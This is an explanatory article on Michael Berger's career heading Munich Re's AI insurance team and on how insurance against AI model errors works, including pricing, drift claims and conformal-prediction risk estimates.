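# Michael Berger: his career and his work on insuring AI errors at Munich Re

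## Berger's career and the growth of Munich Re's AI insurance team

Michael Berger is an insurance specialist who led Insure AI, the team at Munich Re that designs, prices and underwrites insurance against errors made by artificial intelligence (AI) models. Munich Re is a German company and one of the world's leading reinsurers. It first sold this insurance in 2018, under the brand name aiSure, but found few buyers at the time. Berger, who worked from Palo Alto in California, spent much of the following years explaining the product in trade magazines and podcasts. He still held the title of head in September 2025, but a colleague, Michael von Gablenz, held it by February 2026.

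A reinsurer insures insurance companies. An insurer with policies on thousands of houses along one coast can pay for the usual run of fires, but perhaps not for a hurricane that hits all of them. So it gives part of its premiums to a reinsurer, which pays part of the claims in return. The reinsurer mostly looks at how the insurer chooses and prices its risks, rather than at single houses, and at how far the results differ from plan. The usual measure is the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. If an insurer sets its prices so that claims should come to 65 percent of premiums, the reinsurer wants to know how likely a year of 90 or 120 percent is. Berger himself compared this work to insuring AI in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*. He said that a reinsurer already models how results fluctuate around another company's risk assessment, and that his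 team applied the same idea to newer kinds of statistical model. Someone else has built the model, it is right most of the time, and the insurer has to judge how large the losses could be in a bad year.

Much of what the team insures begins as a performance guarantee, an AI vendor's promise to compensate customers if its model does worse than an agreed level. The vendor and the customer agree on a measure (such as the share of fraudulent payments the model misses), a threshold, and what the vendor owes if the error rate exceeds it. In Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, an article based on a podcast interview, Berger explained that Munich Re works out with the vendor where the model performs reliably and does not cover uses outside those limits.

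Such a promise helps a young company sell, but it also puts a liability on the company's balance sheet, as Munich Re points out on its product page, *aiSure*. A customer may well doubt that a start-up could pay. Munich Re takes over the liability for a premium. In *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, says the effect resembles a certificate from TÜV SÜD, the German inspection company, except that Munich Re also pays if the product fails.

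### Education and earlier posts

Berger trained in finance before he trained in data science. Mplify's *Michael Berger*, a speaker profile from a network-industry association, lists a master's in business administration and a PhD in finance from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University, and a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley. He worked for Munich Re in Munich and London, where he structured corporate insurance and reinsurance. Structuring means designing a contract for a risk that no standard policy fits, including which events trigger a payment, how much the insurer pays, and up to what limit. He has been in Palo Alto since 2016.

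His starting year at Munich Re is uncertain. Emerj, an AI research and media company, credited him with 15 years there in its article on his first appearance on its podcast, and with 16 in *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024*, its article on a later one. Emerj (2022) dates the first episode to 3 May 2022, and The AI in Business Podcast (2025) dates the later one to 21 January 2025. The episodes are more than two and a half years apart, but the figures differ by only one year, so at least one of them is imprecise. The first figure implies that he started in 2007, and the second implies about 2009, or 2008 if the later conversation took place in 2024, as the article's title suggests. If he started between 2007 and 2009, he had been at the company for seven to nine years when he moved to California, and for roughly a decade when Munich Re sold its first AI policy.

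In *Insuring AI on the factory floor*, the transcript of a Siemens podcast, Berger told Dewey how he came to work on AI. He said he had always been interested in how people make decisions under uncertainty and how they ought to make them. As more data became available to guide such decisions, he took up data science to learn how to use the data and where machine learning reaches its limits. This, he said, "led to the idea to insure some of the risks related to AI."

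That would mean he had at least begun his data science studies before the end of 2018, though neither the Mplify profile nor the nearly identical one with Siemens' *Insuring AI on the factory floor* dates any of his degrees. Both profiles also mention his move to Palo Alto and his job heading the AI team together, but the two cannot have started at the same time if the first policy came two years after the move. It is unclear what Berger did for Munich Re between 2016 and 2018.

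### From a first policy to a dedicated team

Munich Re launched aiSure at the end of 2018. In *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, a report for the trade magazine Carrier Management, Banham (2022) writes that it was the industry's first insurance for AI and found few takers at first, but that business picked up as more companies moved their operations onto software and machine learning became common. Von Gablenz said in Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that only a few firms were experimenting with AI in critical functions in 2018. Most companies therefore had little reason to insure against AI errors at the time.

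Berger told Computer Weekly that in 2019 the team insured its first large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own. This was three years before ChatGPT made such models familiar to the public. The interview gives neither the client nor the sum, so it is hard to say how much experience the team gained from this early start. The early start does help explain why Berger treated generative AI as a continuation of existing business when the rest of the insurance industry began to ask about it. He saw a false statement from a language model as another kind of model error, and he had been insuring model errors since 2018.

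The dates given for the team seem to conflict. Banham wrote in November 2022 that Munich Re had formed a dedicated AI insurance team "last year", meaning 2021, to scale aiSure and develop further policies. Munich Re writes that its dedicated team has underwritten AI performance risks since 2018. Jascha Prosiegel, the team's underwriting lead for North America, also gave 2018 in his slides for a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar (Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*).

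Both can be right. Most likely, a few people wrote the first policies from 2018 on without a unit of their own, Munich Re gave them one in 2021 when demand had grown, and the unit has since counted the earlier policies as its own history. The Siemens post *Insuring Artificial Intelligence*, dated 2 August 2021, supports the later date for the formal unit. It directs readers to the podcast with Berger, where Dewey introduces him as head of Munich Re's "AI Insurance Unit", so he was running the unit by that summer.

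It is unclear whether Berger founded Munich Re's AI insurance operations, and none of these accounts calls him the founder. His remark to Dewey about "the idea" comes closest to a claim of authorship, but it leaves open whose idea it was and who at Munich Re took it up. Emerj makes the weaker claim that he was "helping to mold" the operations. In an interview in early 2024 he spoke of risks that "my team" had insured since 2018, but a manager may well say this of work that began before he took charge. Munich Re describes von Gablenz as having worked on AI risk and insurance since 2018 too, so Berger was probably not alone at the start. The evidence supports calling him an early member, in all likelihood from the first policies on, and the head of the dedicated team from about its creation.

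The best description of the team in early 2024 is in a Risk & Insurance interview, *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024). Berger gave no headcount but said that half the team worked in the United States and half in Munich. He attributed the split to demand, which was strongest in the US, in Europe including the London market, and in Israel, where companies in fraud detection and cybersecurity were building models they wanted to insure. Requests also came from India and Japan, but he did not count them among his main markets.

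The team's members came from several fields. Prosiegel is an actuary. Bärnreuther has a doctorate in physics and was chief underwriting officer of an insurer of cryptocurrency risks before he joined Berger's team. The guest list of Munich Re's podcast, *AI - Safe and Sound*, also includes a research scientist, Neeraj Sarna, and a market lead, Susana Latorre Bojanini. Urosevic reported in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* that Berger told a conference in 2025 that Munich Re had hired people with doctorates in mathematics and statistics straight from universities, and that the team had worked on its methods with Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley.

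The way the team works explains why its staff is unusual for insurance. Before Munich Re quotes a price, its data scientists talk to the client's data scientists about the model and how the client tests it. When needed, they bring in specialists from elsewhere in the company, such as cybersecurity experts for a model that predicts malware.

The method is thorough and slow. After seven years, Munich Re had a working business with clients in many industries, but in October 2025 Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that the team was "not yet in a really production mode" and still examined every case individually. He also said he was not sure AI insurance was a hot topic yet, even if AI was. IT security had brought by far the most cases, with renewable energy second.

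### The Mosaic partnership and the change of head

In 2024 Berger told Risk & Insurance that his team worked through Munich Re's own primary insurers, the companies in the group that sell policies directly to businesses. One of them, Great Lakes Insurance, backs a product on the current aiSure page. He said the team was also open to working as a reinsurer and could offer other insurers what it had learned in more than five years. This role was more natural for Munich Re, whose main business is reinsurance, and it could help the team grow faster because other insurers would do the selling. But it required insurers willing to issue AI policies under their own names. Berger said very few were, although several had been asking about Munich Re's products.

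Mosaic, a specialist insurer whose lines include cyber and political risk, became such a partner in February 2026. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the scheme offers AI developers and vendors initial coverage of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mixides does not say whether this limit applies to each policy or to the whole scheme. Mosaic underwrites and markets the product through its international network, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analytics. Von Gablenz, whom Mixides quotes as head of Insure AI, said that the arrangement brings aiSure's underwriting experience "to the reinsurance side". Berger had described this step as possible two years earlier. The aiSure page also lists a partnership with iTOO, which takes the cover to South Africa.

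Mosaic sells the cover through its cyber underwriters, which is in some tension with what Berger had said at the 2025 conference, that AI risks "are not cybersecurity risks" and that judging them takes people with the skills of those who build the models. The division of labor may address this, since Munich Re can keep the model analysis while Mosaic's staff deal with brokers and clients. But if volume grows as both companies hope, either the cyber underwriters will have to learn to judge models or Munich Re's specialists will again be the bottleneck.

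Between 2022 and 2025, Berger made his main public appearances on two series, in three publications and at one conference. He appeared on Emerj's podcast *AI in Business* on 3 May 2022, on 21 January 2025 and in an undated episode, *Global AI regulations and their impact on industry leaders*. In 2023 he was on the first two episodes of Munich Re's *AI - Safe and Sound*. In 2024 he appeared in *Risk & Insurance* (3 March), in *Reinsurance News* (21 March, for Willard's *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*) and in *Computer Weekly*. He appeared at the National Insurance Conference of Canada on 18 September 2025.

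Berger's last dated appearance as head of the team is at the Canadian conference. The program, NICC (2025), lists him on a panel about AI-powered threats as "Head of AI Insurance" at Munich Re. Urosevic's report of the session gives the same title, though Urosevic may have copied it from the program. Bärnreuther's mention of Berger's team in the podcast of 28 October 2025 refers to when Bärnreuther joined, so it does not show who led the team that autumn. The Mplify profile still lists Berger as head, but it is undated.

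Munich Re's site, however, lists von Gablenz as Head of Insure AI, in Palo Alto. That page is also undated, so the first firm date for him in the role is Mixides's article of 27 February 2026. The change therefore seems to have come in the five months between the conference and the Mosaic announcement. Von Gablenz had worked on AI risk for as long as Munich Re had sold the cover. No announcement of the handover or profile showing Berger's current role has come to light.

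## How an insurance policy against AI errors works

Berger's case for insuring AI errors separately begins with the claim that every AI model is probabilistic. A model learns patterns from examples and applies them to new cases, so it will get some of those wrong. Good engineering can reduce these errors but not eliminate them. Berger told Insurance Business in an interview that Munich Re takes on the remaining risk of error once his team has analyzed it. Many fraud detectors always give the same answer to the same input, but they are still probabilistic in the sense that it is uncertain which inputs will arrive and which of them the model will misjudge.

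He adds that such errors can happen without negligence. A team can test its model thoroughly and monitor it every day, and the model can still perform badly for a month. This matters because many business policies pay only if the client is legally liable to someone, and liability often depends on fault. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a white paper on US law, explains why such policies are a poor fit for AI errors. A person who sues over a civil wrong must normally show that someone breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. Both are hard to show if nobody can explain why a model gave a particular answer, or if several companies helped build it.

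Berger concludes that existing policies leave a gap. General liability policies cover physical harm and often exclude purely financial losses. Cyber policies and technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) policies, which cover claims over faulty technology products and services, can pay for financial losses, but only if there is a "failure" of the product. One false answer or a few weeks of poor results may not count as a failure, though a model that is wrong all the time may. Berger gave Willard the example of a bank that uses AI to extract information from documents. If the model makes too many mistakes, employees have to redo the work. The bank loses money, but no outsider has a claim against it, so a liability policy does not pay.

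Berger's solution is a separate policy that pays based on the AI's measured performance. He told Risk & Insurance that payment can be triggered by each error or by an error rate that crosses a threshold, whatever the cause. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re likewise promises cover with "no legal liability element".

The points about residual errors and negligence are hard to dispute. The gap in coverage is less certain, because it depends on the wording of each policy and on how courts read it. Munich Re concedes in *Mind the Gap* that the brokers and the insurer who had studied the question earlier reached contradictory conclusions, and it sells the product that would fill the gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some outside support. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that older policies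 leave it unclear whether many AI losses are covered. But it relies mainly on public descriptions of the products, which can suggest broader cover than the contracts provide.

### Errors, negligence, attacks and outages

If attackers shut down an online shop's fraud detector and the shop has to stop selling, the shop has an ordinary business-interruption claim under its cyber policy, as Berger said of a similar case. Cyber and E&O policies also still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Error risk is the risk that the detector misses more fraud than the vendor promised, even though it is running and nobody has attacked it or been careless with it.

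In practice, this cover may overlap with other insurance. If the policy pays whatever the reason for the errors, it should also pay when a careless update raises the error rate, but this is negligence, which an E&O policy might cover too. It is also unclear from public descriptions of the cover which insurer would pay if an attacker left the model running but fed it inputs that made it less accurate.

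An AI model's errors can be hard to isolate. For example, the start-up MKIII predicts which borrowers at US credit unions and community banks will default, and it insures its customers against the model's errors. Lucas, in *AI makes mistakes?*, reports that the insurance pays if defaults exceed the prediction because of "excess errors" by the model, but not because of interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. Munich Re, one of the insurers involved, lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the covered causes on its aiSure page. But a recession makes the model's predictions wrong by changing borrowers' behavior. Settling a claim after a recession will therefore require deciding how many defaults were caused by model error, and the insurer and the lender will have opposite interests in that decision.

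### From the agreement to the payout

Munich Re and the client first agree on how the model may be used. This is harder to define for generative models, because people can ask them almost anything. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* therefore recommends testing the model on a single specified task and restricting the topics and format of queries.

Munich Re and the client then choose the metric. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property model might be guaranteed to give valuations within 10 percent of the final sale price, and a fraud detector to catch at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions. A guarantee on missed fraud alone would not protect the shop from losing honest customers, because a detector that blocks every payment catches all the fraud. One of Munich Re's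 clients, which uses AI to find faults in solar panels, guaranteed both to find every fault and to raise no false alarms.

Berger told Emerj that his team then reviews how the client generates and labels its data, whether the labeling stays consistent over time, and how the client trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. Prosiegel also lists stress tests and checks on how performance varies over time and between parts of the data. When Munich Re examined Fraugster, a company that screens payments for fraud, it tested the algorithm on data that was new to the algorithm and assessed the company's data scientists and IT systems. The team uses the performance data to estimate how much the metric is likely to fluctuate, and uses this estimate to help set the threshold.

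Once the policy is running, the vendor logs the model's predictions and compares them with the correct answers as they become known. Card fraud may come to light within weeks, when cardholders complain about payments they did not make, but a borrower may default years after the model approved the loan. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that all the policies would run for one year, which suits models that check payments better than models that approve mortgages.

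If the model misses its threshold, the customer reports this to the vendor with proof. The vendor compensates the customer and then claims the money from Munich Re. Berger put the maximum cover at between 5 million and 50 million euros per model.

The arithmetic is simple when the policy pays by shortfall:

payout = (observed errors − guaranteed errors) × agreed amount per error

The payout is zero if the model does better than guaranteed, and it cannot exceed the policy's limit. In an invented example, a model makes 5,000 predictions a month, and its vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 2.5 percent, or 125 errors. The observed rate is 3.1 percent, or 155 errors, which is 30 more than guaranteed. If the policy pays 200 euros for each excess error, the payout is 6,000 euros.

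If each error really costs the customer 200 euros, all 155 cost 31,000 euros. The customer bears 25,000 of that, and the policy covers only the unexpected remainder. A policy that paid from the first error would pay the full 31,000 euros and would pay something almost every month, so its premium would have to be much higher.

### Vendors, users and a battery guarantee

In this example, the insurance backs a vendor's promise to its customer. Munich Re also insures companies against their own losses from AI they use, whether they built the model or bought it. Bärnreuther said the team was seeing more business from vendors than from these companies, which buy the cover mainly to limit their risk.

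Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* illustrates the cover for AI users with the example of a regional bank that wants to replace its human property valuers with a model. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had protected it against overvaluation by the valuers, and the bank worries about overvaluation by the model. Munich Re would pay if the model made a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made". This condition is hard to reconcile with Berger's argument, because courts apply a similar test to professionals accused of negligence. Someone would have to judge what a competent valuer would have said about the house, which an agreed error rate makes unnecessary.

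The best-documented vendor case is a guarantee on battery health from TWAICE, a Munich company that estimates how much capacity an electric vehicle's battery has left. It builds a "digital twin", a simulation of the battery that it keeps updating with data from the real one. The alternative is to take the battery out and test it, which Berger said is slow, expensive and not always possible. According to electrive's *Twaice issues new guarantee on battery analysis findings* (2022), TWAICE introduced the guarantee in December 2022 with Munich Re's Great Lakes Insurance.

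According to TWAICE's *Guaranteed performance or your money back!*, a customer receives eight times what it paid TWAICE if the estimate of a battery's state of health is off by more than 2 percent. Carrier Management quotes Berger with the same figures but adds in parentheses that the payment is eight times what the customer paid "for the battery". This is almost certainly a mistake, because TWAICE refers in its announcement to the amount paid for the analytics, and Bärnreuther also described a multiple of what customers paid TWAICE. If the analytics cost 50 euros for a battery worth 10,000 (both figures are invented), the customer would receive 400 euros under TWAICE's terms and 80,000 under Carrier Management's version.

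A single wrong estimate is enough to trigger this guarantee, regardless of the overall error rate, and the payment depends on the price of the service rather than on the customer's loss. That makes the guarantee easy to price, but a customer who scraps a good battery because of a wrong estimate may lose far more than it receives. The customer also needs a reliable measurement to prove the error. TWAICE says there is a clearly defined way to determine a battery's condition, but customers buy the service largely to avoid such tests, so many errors may never lead to a claim.

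### Drift and the claims so far

In 2024 Berger described two kinds of claim, one of which arose by chance. A model that detects financial fraud happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained, and its performance fell. Berger said that nobody had made a mistake and that the underlying data had not changed systematically.

The other kind came from drift, a change in the data after a model goes into use. Prosiegel's slides distinguish two forms of it. If X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the correct answers, the data follow a joint distribution:

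P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Berger describes a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. This fits concept drift, where P(Y | X) changes and the same input now has a different correct output, rather than covariate shift, where P(X) changes and the model receives a different mix of cases. The client's monitoring and retraining did not pick up the change fast enough. The client needed a couple of months to restore the model and lost money in the meantime because the model was making automated decisions.

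Bärnreuther described a similar case involving a model that detected credit card fraud. The model had learned to treat last-minute hotel bookings as a good sign of fraud, but during the pandemic ordinary customers began to book at the last minute too. The model blocked more legitimate payments and missed more fraud, and the team could not retrain it quickly enough. Munich Re had "several small losses". Berger gave no industry or date for the drift claim he described, so this may or may not be the same one.

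The policy pays whether the errors come from bad luck or from drift, but drift is riskier for the insurer. Bad luck at one client tends to even out over many clients and months. Drift continues until someone repairs the model, and an event like the pandemic can disrupt several fraud models at once.

Berger also said that Munich Re had not really seen a loss caused by a data science team's mistake. This only partly supports his premise that errors can happen without negligence. Munich Re reviews teams before it insures them, so it should see fewer mistakes than an insurer that took everyone. And because the policy pays whatever the cause, nobody has much reason to look for fault. It could also be argued that a team that takes months to repair its model has made a mistake. Neither Berger nor Bärnreuther said how many claims there had been or what they cost, so outsiders cannot judge how well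 the premiums have matched the losses.

### Premiums and incentives

Berger told Emerj that tolerance, stability and severity influence the premium. Tolerance is how far performance may fall before the policy pays. In the invented example, raising the guaranteed error rate from 2.5 to 3 percent would allow 150 errors and reduce the payout for the same bad month from 6,000 euros to 1,000. Severity is the cost when the model falls outside the tolerance. If each error cost 400 euros instead of 200, the payout would double.

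The premium also depends on how stable the model's error rate is. Two models might both average 2.3 percent errors, but one stays between 2.2 and 2.4 percent and never crosses a threshold of 2.5, while the other swings between 1.5 and 3.1 percent and crosses it repeatedly. The second needs a higher premium, although it is equally accurate on average. Von Gablenz has said that Munich Re is comfortable with error rates from very low to high, and that the premium will reflect them. A mediocre but predictable model may therefore be cheaper to insure than an excellent but erratic one, if the threshold is set above its usual error rate.

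Berger sees the premium as a signal of what a model's risk costs. A company can include this cost when it works out whether an AI project will be profitable. If two models are about equally useful but one has a much lower premium, the company has a reason to choose it, and developers have a reason to build models like it. Von Gablenz has made the same argument and, according to Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, calls premium pricing a form of "soft regulation".

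The evidence for this is thin. Berger reports that companies have asked Munich Re which techniques they should use to make their models insurable, but he does not say whether any of them then built their models differently. Companies that approach an insurer are also probably more careful than most already. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) offers theoretical support. It models how choices in deploying an algorithm affect the risk of very large losses, and designs contracts that reward companies for taking this risk into account. But it does not show that real contracts work this way. A comparison of insured models with similar uninsured ones, or of the same models before and after Munich Re's review, would help, but no such study has come to light.

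Who pays the premium also matters. Lucas reports that at MKIII the lenders together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. If the lenders pay, the price of its model's risk affects MKIII only indirectly, when a lender complains about the cost or goes elsewhere. An MKIII founder said the insurance's main value was "capital relief", which lets lenders hold less capital against their loans. That is a reason to buy insurance, but it does not by itself lead anyone to build a better model.

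*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes how insurers guaranteed complex mortgage products they could not properly assess before the 2008 financial crisis. They did not demand more transparency, and their guarantees made the products look safer to investors. An insured performance guarantee also makes an AI product easier to trust. The comparison is not entirely fair to Munich Re, whose data scientists examine each model before they insure it. But the incentive depends on the quality of this examination, and a premium based on a poor one would give developers the wrong signal.

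An insured vendor may also become careless because it no longer pays for its model's errors, or it may exaggerate those errors to collect more money. Economists call this moral hazard, and Leung and colleagues list its absence as one of their six conditions for a risk to be insurable. Berger replies that the payout depends on how far the model falls short, and that vendors log the predictions and have access to the ground truth.

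Tying the payout to the shortfall discourages exaggeration fairly well. If a policy paid a lump sum as soon as the error rate crossed the threshold, a client just below it could gain a great deal by inventing one more error. In the example, one invented error earns only 200 euros. That is still a gain, so preventing false claims depends mainly on the records, which are only as reliable as the people who decide what the correct answers were. With vendor cover, the customer who reports an error and the vendor who pays for it are different companies, and the vendor would rather not admit that its product failed. A company that insures its own AI may keep the logs, determine the correct answers and receive the payout itself, so Munich Re would need to check its claims more closely.

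Berger's reply addresses carelessness less well. If a vendor neglected its model, accurate logs would show that the model had become worse, and Munich Re would then pay for the decline. Other parts of the arrangement probably help more. Munich Re does not cover errors below the threshold, and before it offers cover it looks at how quickly a team can retrain its model. After a year, it can raise the price or refuse to renew. A vendor with a failing product will also lose customers, even if it is insured. These protections are weakest in the months between a drop in performance and the next renewal, when Munich Re is paying for the excess errors and the vendor has less reason to hurry with the repair.

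## Estimating how often a model will fail

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but there were none for AI errors when Munich Re began insuring them in 2018. Berger argues that insurers can use test data instead. Developers test a model on cases that were not in its training data. According to Urosevic, Berger said at the Canadian conference that sound tests show how a model's errors are distributed. An insurer can then price the risk "without waiting for claims to materialize."

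Tests supply only part of the price, however. *Risk Assessment For ML Models* (2024), one attendee's notes on a talk by Berger, breaks down the expected cost of claims roughly like this:

expected claims = number of uses × probability of failure × cost per failure

Test data help the insurer estimate the probability of an error. If the contract pays an agreed amount per error, the insurer knows in advance how much it will pay for each one. If the contract covers the client's actual loss, the insurer has to estimate that loss from other information.

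### From a test result to the chance of a payout

In the invented example from the previous section, a vendor guarantees at most 2.5 percent errors on 5,000 predictions a month, so the policy pays from the 126th error. Suppose the model made 200 errors on 10,000 test cases, a rate of 2 percent. If that is exactly its true rate and the errors are independent, it will average 100 errors a month, with a standard deviation of

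√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9 errors

The threshold of 125 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The normal approximation, which treats the monthly count as a bell curve, gives a breach probability of about 0.6 percent.

But the 2 percent error rate is an estimate, and testing another 10,000 cases might have given 1.9 or 2.1 percent. Counting this uncertainty raises the standard deviation to about 12.1 errors and the chance of a breach to about 2 percent. If the true error rate has risen to 2.5 percent since the test, the expected number of errors in a month equals the threshold, and the chance of a breach is about one half.

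At 200 euros per excess error, the same approximation gives an expected payout of about 4 euros a month in the first case, 17 in the second and 880 in the third. Even a 5 percent chance that the rate has risen to 2.5 percent would add more than 40 euros a month, over twice the 17 euros expected from ordinary bad luck. Most of the price depends on how likely the model is to get worse, which is hard to estimate from a test done before the policy starts.

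Errors can also come in clusters, because a model may miss a new kind of fraud hundreds of times. If the errors on any two predictions had a correlation of only 0.001, the average error rate would still be 2 percent, but the standard deviation would grow from 9.9 to about 24 errors, and the chance of a breach would rise from 0.6 percent to about 15 percent.

This may be what Berger meant when he said, in Urosevic's paraphrase, that the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem do not hold for such risks. The remark makes more sense as a warning about errors with a common cause. Taken literally, it would undermine his own argument, because an insurer relies on the law of large numbers whenever it estimates an error rate from a large test set. Tests that cover several periods can reveal some clusters of errors that share a cause, which is a good reason for the checks on variation over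 time that Prosiegel lists.

### Conformal prediction and the 2023 paper

A fraud detector's answer is either right or wrong, but a model that predicts a number, such as a battery's remaining capacity, is almost never exactly right, so a guarantee has to set a tolerance. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, October 2023), which Berger wrote with three colleagues at Munich Re and two researchers at Oxford, is about how often such a model will miss its tolerance. Berger and his co-authors start from a chosen interval I(X) around the model's prediction for an input X and look for an upper bound on the probability that the true value Y falls outside it. "Distribution-free" means they do not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

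They use a statistical method called conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) traces it to Gammerman, Vovk and their team in the 1990s. The method normally solves the opposite problem, in which the user chooses a probability and the method supplies an interval. In Emerj's *Quantifying AI Risk*, Berger gives the example of a model that values a house at between $800,000 and $1.2 million with 90 percent confidence, instead of just giving a value of $1 million.

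The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some cases with known answers that the model has not seen. Suppose the model values houses and there are 99 such cases. The user calculates the model's error on each one and sorts the errors by size. If the next house comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among them, so there is a 90 percent chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest error. The 90 percent interval is the model's valuation plus or minus that error. The remaining 10 percent chance, that the true value falls outside the interval, is the miscoverage, written α. The only assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

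Singh and colleagues run this in reverse. For each new input, they find the largest conformal interval that still fits inside the chosen interval I(X), and note its miscoverage. They then average these values over a hold-out set of inputs, for which they do not need the correct answers. If α is the expected value of this average, their theorem states:

P(Y in I(X)) ≥ 1 − cα

The factor c is 1 for split conformal prediction and 2 for JAW, a method that retrains the model many times, each time leaving out one training case and recording the error on it. JAW makes better use of scarce data, but its guarantee is weaker. If JAW estimates a failure rate of 3 percent, the guaranteed maximum is 6 percent. In the experiments, JAW's estimates were about as safe as if c were 1.

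If the tolerance is 100,000 dollars and the model's error exceeded it on 4 of the 99 houses, the largest interval that fits uses the 95th smallest error, so α is 5 percent. Simple counting gives 4 out of 99, or about 4 percent. With 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the method would give 2.01 percent instead of 2 percent. When the tolerance is the same for every case and the data do not change, the method amounts to counting the errors and adding one, so an insurer gains little from it.

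The bound is "conservative", meaning that the estimated failure probability, averaged over all the test sets that might have been drawn, is not lower than the true one. Overestimating is the safer error for an insurer, because it makes the premium too high rather than too low. But a single test set can still give an estimate that is too low by chance, so an insurer with only one test set still needs the allowance for uncertainty that raised the chance of a breach from 0.6 to 2 percent.

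A more serious problem arises when the tolerance differs between cases, which the theorem allows. Suppose a model must value houses to within 10 percent. It values half of them at 200,000 euros and is off by 50,000 on each, and it values the other half at 1 million and is exactly right, so it fails on half of the houses. For a cheap house, the method estimates a miscoverage of about 50 percent, because half of the model's errors exceed the tolerance of 20,000 euros. For an expensive house, it estimates almost none, because no error exceeds the tolerance of 100,000. The average estimate is about 25 percent, half the true failure rate.

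The proof goes wrong because it uses an average of α levels that vary with the input, while the conformal guarantee applies to a level fixed in advance. An insurer can avoid this problem by measuring errors in percent from the start, so that the tolerance is 10 percent for every house.

The paper's experiments use only simulated data, so Singh and colleagues knew the true failure rate. They computed an outcome from two inputs, added random noise with a standard deviation of 5, and set the tolerance at plus or minus 10. Because of the noise, even a perfect model's predictions would fall outside this tolerance about 4.6 percent of the time, which fits Berger's point that good engineering cannot remove every error.

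They tried four kinds of model on datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, with 100 trials for each combination. The models' root mean square error ranged from 5.4 for polynomial regression to 10.5 for linear regression. The estimates were conservative on average in every combination, and those from split conformal prediction varied most between trials. A version with a percentage tolerance also worked, but the noise in these data had the same spread everywhere, so the test was unlikely to expose the problem with the houses. The paper mentions batteries and medicine doses only as motivating examples, so it is unclear how well the method works on the products Munich Re insures.

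### When the data change after the test

Suppose half of the transactions a fraud detector checks are easy and half are difficult, and it misjudges 1 percent of the easy ones and 3 percent of the difficult ones. Its overall error rate is 2 percent. If difficult transactions grow to three quarters of the total, the overall rate rises to 2.5 percent, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind.

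The theorem of Singh and colleagues covers this case, in which the mix of inputs changes. The method gives more weight to test cases that resemble the new inputs, so the difficult transactions count for more and the estimate rises. In a simulation with a strong shift, only the weighted versions avoided underestimating the risk. But Singh and colleagues assumed they knew the exact weights, which an insurer would have to estimate. Even with the correct weights, the risk estimates varied widely when the shift was large.

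The theorem does not cover a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the mix stays the same but errors on difficult transactions rise from 3 to 4 percent, the overall rate is again 2.5 percent. The new inputs look like the old ones, so the weights do not change and the estimate stays at 2 percent. The shift in hotel bookings behind Munich Re's pandemic claim was such a change. No method that uses only inputs can reliably detect it, because it shows up only in the correct answers for the new inputs.

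Even without any change, the bound applies only to the average case. A shop whose transactions were all difficult would have a 3 percent error rate and exceed the 2.5 percent threshold in about 98 percent of months.

Monitoring can detect a change in the relation once the correct answers arrive. In the example, the vendor could set an alarm for any month with more than 116 errors. At a true error rate of 2 percent, the alarm would go off by mistake in about 5 percent of months. If the rate rose to 2.5 percent, the alarm would have an almost 80 percent chance of going off in the first month. Monitoring works much better for card fraud than for loans, because the correct answers for loans arrive too late.

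After an alarm, the model still has to be repaired. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, study models that choose between two answers. They show that only retraining, not changing the cutoff between the answers, can bring a degraded model's extreme losses back to their earlier level. They also find that a contract should end when the extra risk that renewal would avoid equals the cost of renewing. By this logic, Munich Re's one-year policies are too long for models whose data change quickly, unless the contract requires retraining during the year.

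Later work extends conformal prediction to language models. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, aiming for sets of possible answers that include the correct one 90 percent of the time. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. For several models, the standard method missed the target in more than half of the pairs. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new subject raised the median coverage for every model but also made the answer sets somewhat larger.

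Their theorem also allows the relation between questions and errors to change, but the guarantee then weakens by an amount that nobody can calculate without correct answers from the new subject. Berger's successor, von Gablenz, is an author of this paper, but Berger is not.

A vendor may also replace the language model underneath its product. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines how well a guarantee holds when it is calibrated on one model and used with another. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, coverage was 98 percent when the two models matched. When they differed, it averaged 83 percent and fell to 74 percent in the worst case. An insurer should therefore treat a new version of the underlying model as a new risk and ask for new tests, even if the customers and their questions stay the same.

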